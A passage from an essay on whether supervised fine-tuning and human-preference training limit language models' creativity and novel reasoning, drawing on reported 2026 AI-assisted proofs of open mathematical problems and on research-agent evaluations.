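The bias toward AI writing matters most when a model judge compares tuned writing with human or base-model writing. For example, GPT-4.1 mini almost always preferred the finished Olmo 3 models' stories to the base model's. People might well prefer them too, but the size of the margin is doubtful. If a judge gives every AI story full marks for creativity, its scores also can't show which training method produces more creative stories.

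This problem affects measurements of variety less, because many of them compare the texts with each other and don't rely on a judge to decide which is better. The evidence that tuned models' answers are alike is therefore more reliable than the evidence that those answers are good.

Human preference data may pull models toward familiar answers, but in two studies it also produced the best judges of creative work. Fein and colleagues' reward models, trained on people's choices between stories, agreed with human preferences 78% of the time. Bao and colleagues trained a model on scientists' ratings of hypotheses, including how far apart the ratings were. In 69% of pairs of biology hypotheses, it picked the one the scientist had rated more novel. The best of three leading general-purpose reward models scored 49% on novelty across fields.

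## Results on open mathematical problems and unfamiliar puzzles

Open mathematical problems are a good test of the broadest criticism of SFT and RLHF, that models tuned in these ways can't solve novel or abstract problems. An open problem has no accepted solution for a model to copy, and a computer can check a proof without anyone judging how original or convincing it sounds. In the autumn of 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

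### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the prime numbers. It states that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. If true, this limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate, even for numbers far too large to check by counting. For the first trillion whole numbers, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026).

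On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* notes that he found it with an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the communities around Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof is correct. They used several independent checkers, according to their statement, which is quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

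A checker establishes only that the code proves the formal statement it contains, and that statement could differ from the actual Riemann hypothesis. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as Mathlib defines it and assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

Alpöge had been planning for the problem since his student days, and writes that he steered the work toward the right setting. Claude then supplied the step that he expects to surprise mathematicians most. It imitates a proof of a similar hypothesis for function fields, which behave much like ordinary numbers but come from polynomials. The classic argument uses a polynomial that is zero many times over at every point being counted. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it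 is zero ten times over at each point, there can be at most 100 points.

This repetition, which mathematicians call multiplicity, has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude instead used a long chain of theta lifts, a known technique for turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. The number of lifts is about the square root of the size of the sum over primes that the argument has to bound, so a sum of size one million would need about 1,000 lifts.

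It is too early to say how original the proof is. According to HeadTopics' summary of Alpöge's account, the breakthrough came from combining existing methods, some from outside his field, and Claude proposed key ideas for combining them. Such a combination can still be original. Months earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, and using theta lifts in place of multiplicity may be such a connection. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains ideas that will help elsewhere. Alpöge's attempt to write it out as ordinary text ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, says in the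 Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that he doesn't yet understand it.

No published proof existed for Claude to copy. Alessandro Maria Masullo had privately shared a 900-page draft written without AI, but it did not become public until hours after Alpöge's. Mathematicians are still working through it.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes an earlier attempt, in which the company asked a research version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model didn't prove it, but raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. The success in November could be due to a better model, Alpöge's guidance or both.

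### The local smoothing conjecture

Christopher Sogge posed the local smoothing conjecture in 1991, which is roughly that waves can't stay extremely focused for long. Mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019, according to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). OpenAI's models produced a proof for every dimension on October 18, 2026, and a Lean version followed a day later.

The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports that the proof also settles two other well-known problems, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture is about how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Before OpenAI's work, mathematicians had proved it only in up to three dimensions.

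OpenAI has disclosed less than Alpöge did about what people contributed to finding the local smoothing proof. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls OpenAI's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes how the company asked outside experts how to release them. OpenAI published the proof for other researchers to explain, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The proof's originality therefore remains as uncertain as that of the Riemann proof.

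In an earlier release, from October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, including a proof of the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. It said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. But it withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until other people can use the model. He questions how much help the model had, which a proof checker can't detect.

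The published explanation may also differ from the argument that the computer checked. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the computer-checked proof, written in Lean, doesn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version is still a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who judges a model's originality from such a paper needs to know which argument the paper contains.

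### The invariant subspace problem

A linear operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another vector and preserves sums and multiples. An invariant subspace is a part of the space whose vectors the operator always turns into vectors in that same part. For example, one operator shifts every entry of an infinite list one place to the right and puts a zero in front. The lists that start with zero form an invariant subspace, because the operator turns each of them into a list that also starts with zero.

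The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero subspace and the whole space. A Hilbert space is a space with well-behaved lengths and angles. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample, which proves the answer is no.

Chip's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the construction, which starts with finite-dimensional spaces and operators that reduce every vector to zero if applied often enough. It then joins these into larger and larger systems, with small adjustments at each stage, and the counterexample is the operator they approach in the limit. By ordinary linear algebra, every finite stage beyond one dimension has invariant subspaces, so the difficult part is ensuring that none survives in the limit.

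People seem to have contributed less to the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem than to the Riemann proof. Anthropic credits the counterexample paper and its Lean version to an internal Claude research model, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). The company's researchers confirmed the argument after reading it and improved its presentation. The auditors rebuilt the proof separately, and three checkers accepted it.

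They also confirmed that the proof concerns Hilbert spaces and not just Banach spaces, a broader class in which vectors have lengths but not necessarily angles. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, which gave the model a precedent for the kind of object it needed but did not solve this problem.

### Known methods in new combinations

Mathematicians have had more time to assess a result from May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. With five points, for example, the maximum is seven pairs. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026), the model cleverly combined existing ideas from several fields but introduced no genuinely new techniques. Even so, the mathematician Daniel Litt called it the first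 result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

The result still counts against the critics' claim that human examples don't contain the methods novel problems need. The methods for this problem were available, but nobody had combined them to solve it. A narrower criticism, that tuned models can't invent techniques without precedent, can't be settled until mathematicians understand the newer proofs. Much original work by people doesn't introduce such techniques either.

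### New competition problems and abstract puzzles

Competition problems are new to everyone who enters, and a model's scores can be compared with people's. In July 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that the model had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the students, with no tools, and that former medallists graded its proofs. Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, said the model had received very little training specific to the contest.

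The problems were new but similar in style to past olympiad problems, which are widely available online with their solutions. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, is meant to reduce this advantage by requiring the solver to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that the final version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did worse than a preview version. The drop is weak evidence that post-training a model for release harms its abstract reasoning, because the two versions may also have differed in size or in how much computing they used per puzzle.

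### What the companies disclose about training

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how it trained the models behind the autumn results, including how many of the examples people wrote, how much it used human ratings, and which rewards taught the models to write proofs. Anthropic declined to comment on the Riemann proof, according to Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that Alpöge's documents don't give a procedure that the public could repeat.

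Alexander Wei, who led the work on OpenAI's olympiad model, credited its performance to "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and more computing power while the model works on a problem. If OpenAI's newer models use the same approach, human-written examples may have contributed little to their proofs. But Wei did not describe the training data or rewards.

The models very probably had some SFT and preference training. They belong to the same families as the Claude and ChatGPT products, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both used human preferences to tune earlier chat models. Alpöge also describes working with Claude over several months, which would be difficult with a model that had never learned to follow instructions.

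### What the proofs show about SFT and RLHF

If the models did have such training, the proofs are counterexamples to the claim that no model trained with SFT and RLHF can produce novel reasoning. This holds even though Alpöge helped, because by his account Claude supplied an essential step that he had not.

The proofs don't show that human examples or ratings gave the models this ability. It could have come from pretraining, from RLVR or from long computation on each problem. SFT and RLHF could even have made the models worse at mathematics, with other training more than making up for the loss. To find out, a developer would have to train copies of one base model with and without the human data, then give them the same problems and number of attempts.

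A published proof also gives little evidence of how reliably a model reasons. As with pass@k, a model with a tiny success rate can succeed given enough attempts, and a proof checker can identify the successful attempt automatically. A company with enough computing power could therefore publish a proof that its model hardly ever finds.

For the same reason, the proofs don't rule out that post-training narrows the range of methods a model tries. A model that favours a few approaches can still solve many open problems if those approaches suit them. The share of attempted problems that a model solves is more informative than a list of successes, and OpenAI published information about the number attempted in its October collection. But that share doesn't show what the same model would have solved with different training.

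### Research that no program can check

According to Understanding AI, the ability to prove theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. In a July 2026 preprint described in R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program*, researchers tested AI agents on more open-ended work. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to investigate questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, which meant reviewing the literature, running experiments and writing up the results. The researchers who had done the original work scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

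The agents responded uncreatively to flaws in their research designs and were poor at backtracking from dead ends. Critics of SFT and RLHF would expect these weaknesses, but the experiment didn't compare agents with different training, so it can't show what caused them. It also covered only two questions, the graders had worked on the same questions themselves, and the agents predate the models that produced the autumn proofs. The agents' task was also harder in one respect than proving theorems in Lean, which can reject a faulty proof within minutes, because no program could check whether a research design was worth pursuing.
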